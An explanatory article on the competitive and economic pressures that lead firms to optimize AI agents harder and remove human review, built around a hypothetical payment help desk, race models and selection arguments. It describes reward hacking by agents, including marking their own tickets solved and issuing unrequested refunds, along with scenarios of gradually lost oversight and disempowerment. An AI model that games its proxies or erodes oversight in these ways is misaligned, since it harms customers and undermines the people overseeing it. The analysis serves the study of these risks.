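# Competitive and economic incentives to raise optimization strength and autonomy in AI systems

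## How a company decides how hard to optimize and how much to automate

Companies that build or use AI systems choose how hard to optimize them for measurable targets, which decisions to leave to people, and how much the software may do alone. Human review costs wages, and a slow product loses customers to a faster one, so companies have a financial incentive to optimize harder and automate more. The risk of lawsuits, refunds and lost customers gives them a reason to limit both. Researchers disagree about which pressures are stronger. The disagreement matters most for agents, which are AI systems that take actions with tools as well as answer questions, because an agent's mistake can move money or delete a record before anyone reviews it.

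An imaginary online payment company uses an AI agent on its help desk. The agent reads each customer's message (a ticket), writes a reply, and proposes changes to the customer's account for an employee to approve. Managers want customers' problems solved, but they can't observe that directly, so they score the agent on tickets resolved. This score is a proxy, meaning a measurable target, such as clicks or passed tests, that stands in for what the company wants.

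Some companies charge by this proxy. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, charges $0.99 for each conversation that its agent Fin resolves. Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer either confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more (Sher, *Fin AI Agent outcomes*). A customer who leaves in frustration therefore counts as a resolution, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. Intercom drops the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation. A forum user pointed out in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026) that this correction misses customers who give up on the chat and send an email instead.

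A company can use a stricter measure. Zendesk, a competitor, has a language model read the conversation and judge whether the agent dealt with the request, according to Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*. This is a better proxy, but a transcript can't show whether a promised refund arrived. The industry has no common standard for "solved", as TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem* reports, and the vendor both chooses the definition and bills the customer.

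### What goes wrong when the score becomes the target

A loose proxy does little damage until someone optimizes for it. Most customers who stop replying probably did get their answer. But if the company rewards the agent when customers stop replying, the agent can earn that reward without solving their problems. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the real goal once someone optimizes hard for it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the observation about monetary policy in 1975.

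*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways in which it happens, and a help desk could suffer from all of them:

- Regressional: the score and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so the replies with the very best scores owe some of their success to luck, such as customers who got busy and never wrote back.
- Extremal: a pattern that held in the normal range fails outside it. Shorter replies may help up to a point, and a one-word reply helps nobody.
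- Causal: short conversations go along with solved problems, but cutting a conversation short doesn't solve anything.
- Adversarial: the agent manipulates the count itself, for instance by marking its own tickets as solved.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, ran an experiment close to the help-desk case. They gave language models a record of an agent's past actions and the feedback it got, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of 40 cases across sales, service, medicine and finance, leading models of the time took actions that had scored well in the past but went against the interests of the user or the business. The models had not been retrained, so the record alone was enough to produce this behavior. In one of the paper's illustrations, a service agent learns to associate refunds with good ratings and starts offering refunds to people who haven't asked.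 The researchers wrote the records by hand, so the 60% figure measures how readily models follow misleading feedback when it is present, not how often it appears in real customer records.

### Three choices that are easy to confuse

Suppose the payment company decides to "do more with AI". It could train the agent harder on tickets resolved. It could let account changes go through without the employee's approval. Or it could give the agent a new power, such as sending refunds.

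A company can raise optimization strength, which is how far it pushes a system to increase its proxy, by training the system harder. It can also have the agent draft fifty replies and send the one a scoring model rates highest. Regularization is any limit in training that keeps a system from optimizing its proxy too far. A common form, the KL penalty, penalizes the model for drifting from its starting behavior.

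The employee's approval is a human checkpoint. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) describe a checkpoint as a pause at a fixed step, regardless of the quality of the agent's work, where a person can approve, reject or correct that work. They distinguish it from escalation, where the agent decides when to stop and ask. The protection a checkpoint gives depends on what the person can see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level detail, and recommends measuring what overseers actually detect. A checkpoint's catch rate is the share of harmful actions it stops.

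Whether an agent can send refunds depends on its reach, meaning the tools and records it can access. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) call this agency and separate it from how much an agent works without its user. Their example of low reach with little supervision is an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background. The reverse case is an agent with many tools that keeps stopping for feedback. If autonomy means the range of actions a system may take without a person's approval, a company can increase it by removing a checkpoint from an existing power or by adding a new power with no checkpoint.

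A firm can tighten one of these while loosening another, and often it should. Safin and Balta argue that cutting an agent's reach lowers the risk and so may permit less supervision. One of their examples is an agent that scans new legislation all day and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. It runs almost unsupervised but can't alter any official record. The payment company could similarly stop approving refunds one by one, cap them at $50, and hold each for a day so that staff can still cancel it. A regulator who counted only checkpoints would wrongly conclude that the company had become more reckless. Conversely, a company could keep every approval step while training the agent much harder to maximize the number of tickets resolved. The employee who checks account changes would never see the thousands of replies that dismiss customers without helping them.

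The choices also differ in what the company has to pay for. Having people approve the agent's actions adds wages for each action, extra training requires computing power up front, and new powers require engineering work to connect the agent to other systems. Sometimes different people make these choices. For example, Intercom supplies Fin, and the client business configures the rules for handing customers to a person.

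Official guidance also treats these choices separately. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) lists limits on an agent's powers separately from checkpoints that need human approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve each step once agents carry out long chains of actions, and recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability.

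### When a company gains by dropping a check

Each review by the employee who approves account changes costs the company an amount c in wages and delay. A proposed change is harmful with probability p, and a harmful change does damage h if it goes through. The employee stops a share q of the harmful changes, called the catch rate, so each review prevents q·p·h of damage on average.

The company itself pays only a fraction φ of that damage, the share of harm borne. The rest is an externality, a cost of the firm's choice that falls on others. So the company gains by removing the check when

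c > φ·q·p·h

while the company and everyone else, taken together, gain only when c > q·p·h.

Suppose a company spends $4 to have an employee approve each change. One change in 1,000 would hand a customer's account to a fraudster, who would do $10,000 of damage, and the employee catches half of these. Each check then prevents an average of 0.5 × 0.001 × $10,000 = $5 of damage, which makes it worthwhile for society. But if the company reimburses only 30% of customers' losses and suffers no other penalty, each check saves it only $1.50, so it drops the checks. Over a million changes, the company gains $2.5 million, its customers lose $3.5 million, and fraudsters hijack 500 more accounts.

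The company drops a check worth keeping, even though it knows every number and no one involved is careless. It would keep the check if it bore more than 80% of the harm. American negligence law has a test of the same form, from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, which compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of the harm times its size. A court that applied this test here would compare the $4 cost of the check with the full $5 of expected harm.

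The same arithmetic can justify dropping a check. If the employee catches fewer than 40% of the harmful changes, the approval prevents less than $4 of damage and isn't worth its cost to anyone. If the company narrows the agent's reach so that a hijacked account can lose at most $5,000, the check is worth only $2.50, which is also less than it costs. Removing a check is therefore weak evidence of a bad incentive until someone has estimated the other terms in the calculation.

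Those terms also move together. A company can cut c by telling staff to approve faster, but q will probably fall as well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that reading every change and running the tests takes a reviewer far more effort than clicking approve, and that when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, a shallow look becomes rational even for someone who means to be careful. The reviewer is in effect applying the company's rule with a still smaller φ, since a clerk bears almost none of the loss when a stranger's account goes missing.

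### When a company stops optimizing

A similar rule covers optimization strength. Let x be how hard the company trains the agent on tickets resolved. Suppose the score rises as 10x, while the true value of the agent's work is 10x − x². The shortfall, x², is the part of the score that no longer corresponds to any help. True value climbs to 25 at x = 5, then falls to zero at x = 10, while the score keeps rising.

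If customers noticed the entire shortfall and took their money elsewhere, revenue would match true value and the company would stop at x = 5. If they notice only a fraction v of the shortfall, revenue is 10x − vx², and the company does best at x = 5/v.

| Fraction of the shortfall customers notice (v) | Where the company stops (x) | Score | Revenue | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
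| 0.8 | 6.25 | 62.5 | 31.25 | about 23.4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 200 | 100 | −200 |

When customers notice 80% of the shortfall, the damage is slight. When they notice half, the company trains the agent until it is worth nothing to them, and earns twice what it would have earned from fully attentive customers. When they notice less than half, they would be better off with no agent. Regularization that held training at x = 5 would fix this, but when customers notice half the shortfall (v = 0.5), it would reduce the company's revenue by 12.5, so the company has a reason to loosen it.

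The smooth hump, in which results rise and then fall with more optimization, is an assumption. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this pattern in language-model training in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), but not every proxy behaves this way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that if a score is too high by the same amount for every reply, it still ranks the replies correctly, and optimizing it does no harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that the outcome depends on how extreme the proxy's errors can get compared with the real goal. Where extreme errors are rare, more optimization stays useful. As they become more common, it becomes useless and then harmful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives some mathematical support for a useful middle, proving that, under stated conditions, some imperfect proxy improves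 on the status quo if the agent is constrained tightly enough.

Both rules are illustrations with invented numbers. The later evidence on lawsuits, customers, trading firms and driverless cars gives rough estimates of the terms. The two most important terms are φ and v, each of which is the share of a loss that falls on the company that caused it.

### The alignment tax and four views of where it leads

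If the payment company kept its $4 check and held training at x = 5 anyway, it would be paying an alignment tax, which is the money, time or performance that a developer gives up to make a system behave as intended. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided these taxes into worse performance on some tasks, higher development costs and a longer time to market. His rough guess was that turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. He thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers could switch suppliers so easily.

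The tax can also be negative. In the human evaluations that Leike cites, people preferred a small InstructGPT model to a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. Making the model do what users asked improved the product. The figures date from the first generation of commercial language models, but they show that safety work does not always reduce sales. For cases where it does, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between finding ways to get the tax paid and making it smaller, as EA Forum's *alignment tax* summarizes. At the payment company, a law that raised φ would do the first, and a cheaper way to check account changes would do the second.

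People who study these incentives hold four broad views. One is that competition pushes firms to optimize harder and remove people, because a company that holds back loses business to a rival that doesn't. Another is that markets reward caution, because the owner of an agent that misbehaves loses customers, contracts and money. A third is that the outcome depends on who pays for the harm and who can check the work. Catalini, Hui and Wu take this view in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). They predict that without shared means of verification and strict pricing of liability, markets will drift toward an economy with much measured activity and little human control. The fourth is that removing human approval can make systems safer when reviewers catch few problems and the company replaces them with a better safeguard.

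## The view that competition pushes firms to optimize harder and remove people

The imaginary payment company saved a net $2.50 on each account change by dropping its $4 check, and it can use that money to cut its fees. A rival that still pays an employee to read every change must match the lower fees out of its own profit or lose customers. People who hold this view expect the same pressure wherever companies compete using AI, including among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

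### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which gives every team a utility of 0.

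A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 1 − e if a rival's does. The number e, called enmity, runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For companies, e is roughly the share of the prize that the loser misses out on.

Suppose that all teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with probability s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about that much. If the runner-up stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. It is indifferent between the two when

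s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e.

The leader can't be any safer than this without tempting the runner-up to overtake, and it has no reason to be less safe, because it will win anyway. If Δ/e is above 1, the leader takes every precaution.

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. With enmity of 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The leader can't choose a higher safety level without being overtaken. If it chose 0.6 at enmity 0.5, the runner-up could win with safety just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the runner-up, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the runner-up would overtake with a more dangerous AI.

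Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which teams know only their own capability, or not even that. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

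Adding teams raises the risk in every row. More information also tends to raise it, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. There are exceptions. If enmity is 0.5, capabilities range up to 4 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

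The model predicts cuts to any precaution that delays the finish, without distinguishing between training, checkpoints and powers. For a frontier developer, that would mean cutting testing and regularization more than the approval of individual actions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a race leaves less time to find out which precautions work. A developer is safe as long as its systems stay below the capability level it knows how to handle. Racing raises capability sooner and pulls researchers away from the work that would raise the safe level.

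Direct evidence that developers behave this way is harder to find. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that competitors undervalue waiting because they fear coming second, and points to major AI labs that shut down their safety teams. But a company can close a team for other reasons, such as moving its members into product groups, so a race may not have caused these closures.

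### Selection without a finish line

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition can weaken safety even without a single prize to win, by the same logic as natural selection. Many companies can run help desks at a profit, for example, with no point at which one of them wins and the competition ends. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three conditions because companies give them different goals and limits, developers build new versions out of old ones, and buyers copy whatever performs well.

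Small advantages compound under these conditions. Suppose 10% of agents run with loose limits and the rest with strict ones, and the ratio of loose to strict agents grows by 20% with each round of purchasing. The ratio starts at 1 to 9, and after 20 rounds loose agents make up 81% of the total, even if no company ever decided to become less careful. If the ratio grows by only 1% per round, the same change takes about 370 rounds. If losses from lawsuits and departing customers outweigh the advantage of loose limits, the share of loose agents shrinks instead.

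Hendrycks expects companies that set looser limits on their agents to outcompete others, because their agents have more options. For example, if one company tells its agent not to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it, the second agent may rarely do anything illegal, but it can do so when an undetected violation would be profitable. By this reasoning, competition would increase optimization strength, since each limit a company removes gives its agent another way to raise its score.

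In *What failure looks like*, Christiano makes the same prediction for a different reason. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly and badly for goals that they can't. He contrasts, for example, reducing reported crime with preventing crime, and increasing someone's reported life satisfaction with helping them live a good life. Machine learning widens the difference because it can try a huge number of strategies. The payment company could test a thousand ways of ending a chat and know within a week which one resolves the most tickets, but it has no equally fast test of whether customers' problems stayed solved.

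This process can start without competition, since a monopoly would also find it easier to optimize the number of tickets resolved than the quality of service. Competition makes the process harder to stop, and Christiano expects countries that do slow it down to fall behind economically and militarily. He is warning about what would happen if researchers failed to make AI systems try to do what people want, not predicting that they will fail.

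### Why people become the bottleneck

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which recommends a route and leaves the driving to a person. People would review the AI's answers and carry them out themselves. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replies that such tools will lose to agents, because customers want to reach their destination and directions are only a substitute. On this view, a company that can sell the finished job will give its software the powers needed to finish it.

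The argument about checkpoints rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts come to take up most of the time. If the payment company's agent needs two minutes to prepare an account change and the employee needs two minutes to approve it, removing the employee halves the total. If a better model does its part in 12 seconds, the employee accounts for 91% of the time, and removing the approval step makes the process 11 times faster. As the AI improves, a company therefore gets a larger speedup from removing the person. Gwern gives high-speed trading as a case where firms can't keep many people in the loop.

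Speed matters in the company's rule because c, the cost of a review, includes delay. A two-minute review does little harm to the business when every competitor takes an hour. If rivals answer in seconds, the same review loses customers, even though it prevents as much fraud as before. But the gain from speed depends on whether anyone is waiting. A customer changing an email address may not care if it takes two minutes, and in that case the 11-fold speedup is worth very little.

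People can also stop improving the result. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing through their own mistakes, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. The example supports removing people on the grounds that they make the result worse, which is a separate reason from saving their wages.

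Hendrycks predicts that companies will begin with careful checks, and that after months or years without a correction, "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency". A lack of corrections is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. At the payment company, the employee stops about one harmful change in every 2,000 reviewed, so a run of 1,000 reviews will contain no corrections about 61% of the time. An inattentive reviewer would also produce an empty log, which a manager could mistake for proof that the agent is reliable.

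*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) extends this to a whole economy. In its story, software companies start selling a "management assistant" that recommends more profitable decisions. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so nearly all companies automate. The most automated firms negotiate faster and trade mostly with each other, forming what Critch calls a production web. Eventually even their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. Over the course of the story, checkpoints disappear and the software steadily becomes able to do more, including managing staff and closing deals.

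He tells other versions in which engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate to keep up, and they end the same way. He argues that it hardly matters which company takes which step. If one firm holds back, others do the work it gave up, so fixing or shutting down a single company changes little.

This could happen even if each company's software did what its owners wanted and warned the board about where things were heading. Meetings with the board take time, and a board that insists on them might lose deals to one that doesn't. Each board would then cut back its own supervision, though it would prefer that none of them did. To stop, the boards would need an agreement with each other, which better software for any one of them can't supply. The story shows only that such an outcome is coherent. It includes no estimate of how much business a firm would lose by keeping its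 meetings.

### Why customers and governments might not stop it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect firms that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage against those that hand over control. They argue that this process could also weaken the customers and regulators who would normally resist it. Firms have other incentives to replace people with AI. A company can copy a trained AI system for the cost of computing power, but it has to train each new employee from the beginning. It also pays taxes and social contributions on its staff and must meet safety rules for them, while software carries few equivalent obligations. Once a company expects to automate a job, it has less reason to train people for it. The paper predicts that firms will keep fewer checkpoints and let software make more decisions, such as which suppliers and investments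 to choose.

The training incentive could make a checkpoint ineffective before anyone removes it. If the payment company stops teaching its staff to recognize fraud, their catch rate could fall below the 40% needed to justify the review. The company could then be right to drop the review, even though its own decision to stop the training caused the problem.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could also weaken the people who might object. About 60% of US GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies serve people's wants largely because people earn money by working and then spend it. If AI takes over the work and nothing replaces the wages, unhappy customers have less money to take elsewhere. Companies can meanwhile use their profits to lobby against regulation. In the two rules for the payment company, v falls because customers' reactions cost the company less,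 and φ falls because the law makes it pay for less of the harm, so each step would make the next one cheaper.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. The criticism is reasonable, because unemployed voters, failed products or a financial crisis could interrupt investment in AI long before consumers lost their economic influence.

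Economists have formalized the selection argument. Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a 2023 model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than normal ones. If buyers can't perfectly distinguish mutants from machines that work properly, the mutants take over in every stable outcome, and human consumption falls to zero. This extreme result arises because prices can't steer money toward good machines when buyers can't identify them, which is why some economists think the outcome depends on who can check the work.

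### What selection needs in order to remove restraint

Selection removes restraint only if restraint puts a firm at a disadvantage, and people's preference for InstructGPT showed that it may not. Hendrycks acknowledges some economic incentives to make models safer but thinks the desire for performance outweighs them. He points to the history of the field. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Developers gave up that transparency when they moved to deep learning, where systems such as AlphaZero teach themselves. This is good evidence that developers will accept a system they can't inspect in exchange for a large gain in performance. It is much weaker evidence that they will drop precautions that sacrifice little, such as holding a refund for a day.

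For the argument to hold, restraint also has to worsen the results that buyers and managers compare, and the harm from dropping it has to stay out of those results. In one of Hendrycks's own examples of selection outside biology, the harm did affect people's choices. Internet Explorer lost its users despite Microsoft's monopoly, partly because it had a reputation for being unstable and vulnerable to attack. Users could see a browser crash, but a customer of the payment company can't see whether anyone reviews account changes until a fraudster takes over the account, and even then may blame bad luck. The argument is therefore most convincing for precautions against rare or hidden harms, and least convincing for faults that users run into every day.

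The market also affects how fast this works. Hendrycks notes that AI systems could go through many generations in minutes. But a bank that signs a three-year software contract chooses a vendor once in those three years, however often the vendor updates its model. If a vendor tests its agents every night on how many tickets they resolve, selection inside the vendor could be fast while selection between vendors stays slow. A company with healthy profits and few rivals can also pay for a $4 check for years without going out of business.

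Finally, a rule that binds everyone removes the disadvantage. If the law required every payment company to review account changes, none could undercut the others by skipping the reviews. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that drives selection. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a country but has trouble doing so between countries. In Critch's story, countries with strict rules either loosen them or fall behind countries without strict rules.

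This objection is stronger for training than for use. A country can require every company that serves its residents to perform a check, so a foreign competitor gains nothing in that market by being based elsewhere. But the country can't do much about a foreign developer that takes fewer precautions in training and gets a better model sooner. Some employees of frontier developers likewise say that no lab can slow down alone.

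### Races with more than one winner

The model of Armstrong and colleagues assumes that precautions slow the winner down and that only one team wins. Both assumptions often fail in business. If a precaution improves the product, a team will take it even in a race. The model then applies only to precautions that slow a team down, and it doesn't show how many of those there are.

A market with room for several companies has low enmity. If the runner-up keeps 80% of the prize, e is 0.2, and a leader with a gap of 0.2 takes every precaution. A closer race is still dangerous, because with a gap of 0.05 the leader's safety is only 0.25.

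*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries instead of companies and makes both the outcome and the size of the prize uncertain. A lead only improves a country's odds of winning, whereas in the 2013 model the highest score always wins. The winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Racing carries a 15% chance of disaster, which leaves both with nothing. If two equal rivals both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. When W is 0.1, pausing is worth 0.95 to each, while racing is worth at most 0.85, even to a country that would be certain to win. When W is 1, pausing is worth only 0.5, so a country that could raise its chance of winning to 70% by racing would do so, because it would get 0.7 × 0.85, or about 0.6. For equal rivals, racing can't be the better choice unless W is above 0.3, so much of the disagreement about races is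 about how large W is.

Companies can also watch each other and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a full pause to full speed. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has moved past a safety threshold, which rises as safety research progresses. When the danger is low, racing at full speed is stable, and two tied firms can't sustain a permanent slowdown. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes in its account of the model that high danger rules out perpetual racing. Racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

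The two models differ on the effect of information about rivals. In the 2013 model, teams are safest when they know nothing about each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain, presumably because a firm can't respond to cheating it doesn't see. The results probably differ because teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can use information only to judge how much safety to give up, while firms that interact repeatedly can use it to enforce a slowdown.

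The number of companies still matters in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In its model, splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory test in which players' choices depended on whether they were behind, how their opponent behaved and how the first round went. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, the races were short, and a player's unsafe choices put only that player at risk, so the results are more a reason for further experiments than a measurement of how companies behave.

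The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model slow down because a catastrophe would hit both of them. Most of the harm from a help desk falls on customers instead. When the payment company drops its check, customers can have their accounts hijacked, but neither the company nor its rivals face a catastrophe. For harms like these, the pressure to be careful has to come from customers, courts or regulators.

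## The view that markets reward caution

If the payment company's agent sent refunds to the wrong people every day, the company would lose money and customers until it fixed the agent or switched it off, even if no court or regulator stepped in. People who hold this view expect most badly controlled AI to fail like this, often and at its owner's expense, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep it under control.

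Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that markets reward caution in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades as people and institutions adapted. They expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs, mainly because of market forces: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense."

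They expect companies to monitor agents and step in when something looks wrong, to give agents only the access they need, and to make agents' actions reversible. The payment company's one-day hold on refunds is one such control. They don't expect companies to have a person approve every action, because that gives up most of the benefit of automation. Either the person starts approving everything without looking, or the company loses out to a less safe competitor.

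Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that companies will gain much from optimizing a system hard for a single score. One game-playing agent, trained to collect points in a boat race, kept circling to hit the same targets and never finished. They think that agents trained this way will be more useless than dangerous in open-ended work. Under the earlier rule for when a company stops optimizing, this assumes that customers notice most of the shortfall. That is plausible when the failure is as obvious as the boat's, but less so for a help desk whose frustrated customers give up without complaining.

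### Why unreliable agents are hard to sell

An agent can be capable without being reliable. If it always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, a company can automate those and give the rest to people. If it succeeds on 70% but fails unpredictably, someone has to check all its work. Narayanan (2026) reports in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the accuracy of models from three leading developers rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that for now an agent can have only two of these three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without people.

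Under the payment company's rule for dropping a check, an agent's unreliability protects customers because it gives the company a financial reason to keep the check. Suppose the agent makes an ordinary mistake in one account change out of 50. Each mistake costs the company $600 in refunds, staff time and lost business, and the employee catches 80% of these mistakes. Each review then saves the company an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $600 = $9.60, well above its $4 cost, even without counting any fraud it prevents.

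But this protection weakens as the agent improves. At one mistake in 200, the review saves the company only $2.40 in ordinary mistakes and $1.50 in fraud, for a total of $3.90, so the company drops it. The review was still preventing $7.40 of damage, but customers bear most of the cost of fraud. The company had been paying for the review because ordinary mistakes were frequent, and the review also caught rare, serious ones.

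Narayanan expects reliability to keep improving, so both his limit on what agents can do and this protection may be temporary.

### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about people, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple techniques that were decades old. They argue that safety is a major reason for this, because it is hard to test a complex model for every situation it will be used in.

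One example is a tool made by the medical software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly "predicting" diagnoses that doctors had already made. The example shows why buyers should be wary of complex models, but also that hospitals can adopt a bad one, since the tool was already in use when outsiders discovered how poorly it worked.

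Development also takes longer when mistakes can do serious damage. The game-playing system AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but developers of driverless cars needed more than two decades because they couldn't let a car learn by crashing.

Medicine has adopted AI slowly too. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% of American doctors said in 2024 that they asked chatbots for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. They credit malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices with preventing irresponsible use. All three are pressures from outside the market, so the example is weak evidence about whether competition for patients alone would have the same effect.

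Software engineering is a better test because it has few regulatory barriers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents increased the amount of code written eightfold but the number of releases by only 30%. They infer that people still have to decide what to build and take responsibility for what they deliver. The gap fits that explanation, but it would also appear if much of the extra code were not worth releasing.

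They regard stories of poorly supervised agents deleting company databases as exceptions that spread online because such carelessness is unusual. But everyone notices a deleted database, whereas a company may not discover a security flaw for months. In a separate collection of coding sessions that they cite, code written with little human supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. The developers in that collection had volunteered their data, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere.

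### What customers and courts can do

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, examined the incentives for safety more formally in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They started from the standard economic result that companies invest the right amount in safety when the market functions well and both companies and customers know exactly how much harm to expect from a product. Customers pay less for dangerous products, and a company that sells them loses its reputation. Liability law and regulation are supposed to correct the market when customers lack information or the harm falls on someone else.

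Askell and colleagues think that all three incentives are weaker for AI than for most products. Customers can't inspect a neural network, and if they wait for accidents to reveal the danger, some of them will be harmed. The developer may not understand the system either, in which case it will underestimate p, the probability of harm, and invest too little in safety even if it would have to pay for all the harm it caused.

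The harm may also fall on outsiders. If a court buys a biased tool for assessing defendants, the defendants suffer while the court remains satisfied with the tool. Some harms are too diffuse to blame on one company, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online. Others are too large for any company to pay for. Without insurance, a company worth $1 billion that causes $10 billion of damage can pay for at most 10% of it, even if it is legally liable for all of it.

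Regulating AI is difficult because it requires detailed technical knowledge, companies can move to another country, and AI can develop faster than rules do. A company that suddenly leaped years ahead might gain a decisive advantage before customers or courts could react.

Competition makes it harder for a company to be careful even when it would like to be. Askell and colleagues describe a game between two companies, each of which chooses whether to develop its AI responsibly. With invented numbers, one company's profits might be:

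| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 1 |
| Company is careless | 12 | 4 |

A company earns 2 more by being careless if its rival is careful, and 3 more if its rival is careless. Both are therefore careless and earn 4 each, although each would earn 10 if both were careful.

If lawsuits, fines and lost customers cost a careless company 4, being careful earns it more whatever its rival does. If the penalty is only 2.5, a company should be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. If the penalty is below 2, both companies are careless again. The penalty has to exceed what a company gains over its rivals by being careless, but it doesn't have to equal the full harm to society.

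Companies can try to build that trust through industry bodies. Askell and colleagues note that the US nuclear industry's own inspection organization has a better reputation than a similar program in the chemical industry. This may be because the nuclear organization works with a government regulator that can impose sanctions.

Their analysis assumes that being early is valuable. But they acknowledge that companies that enter a market later often do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. A company that can wait and learn this way has less reason to rush.

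### Where supporters of this view want regulation

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think markets alone are enough. They write that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, and list steamboats, mines, meatpacking, garment factories and early aviation. Companies in these industries could leave other people to bear the consequences of poor safety, and the races ended when regulation made the companies bear them. Askell and colleagues similarly credit regulation with keeping drug companies from racing to sell untested medicines, even though reaching the market first is valuable. On both accounts, an industry that looks naturally careful may be careful because of decades of law.

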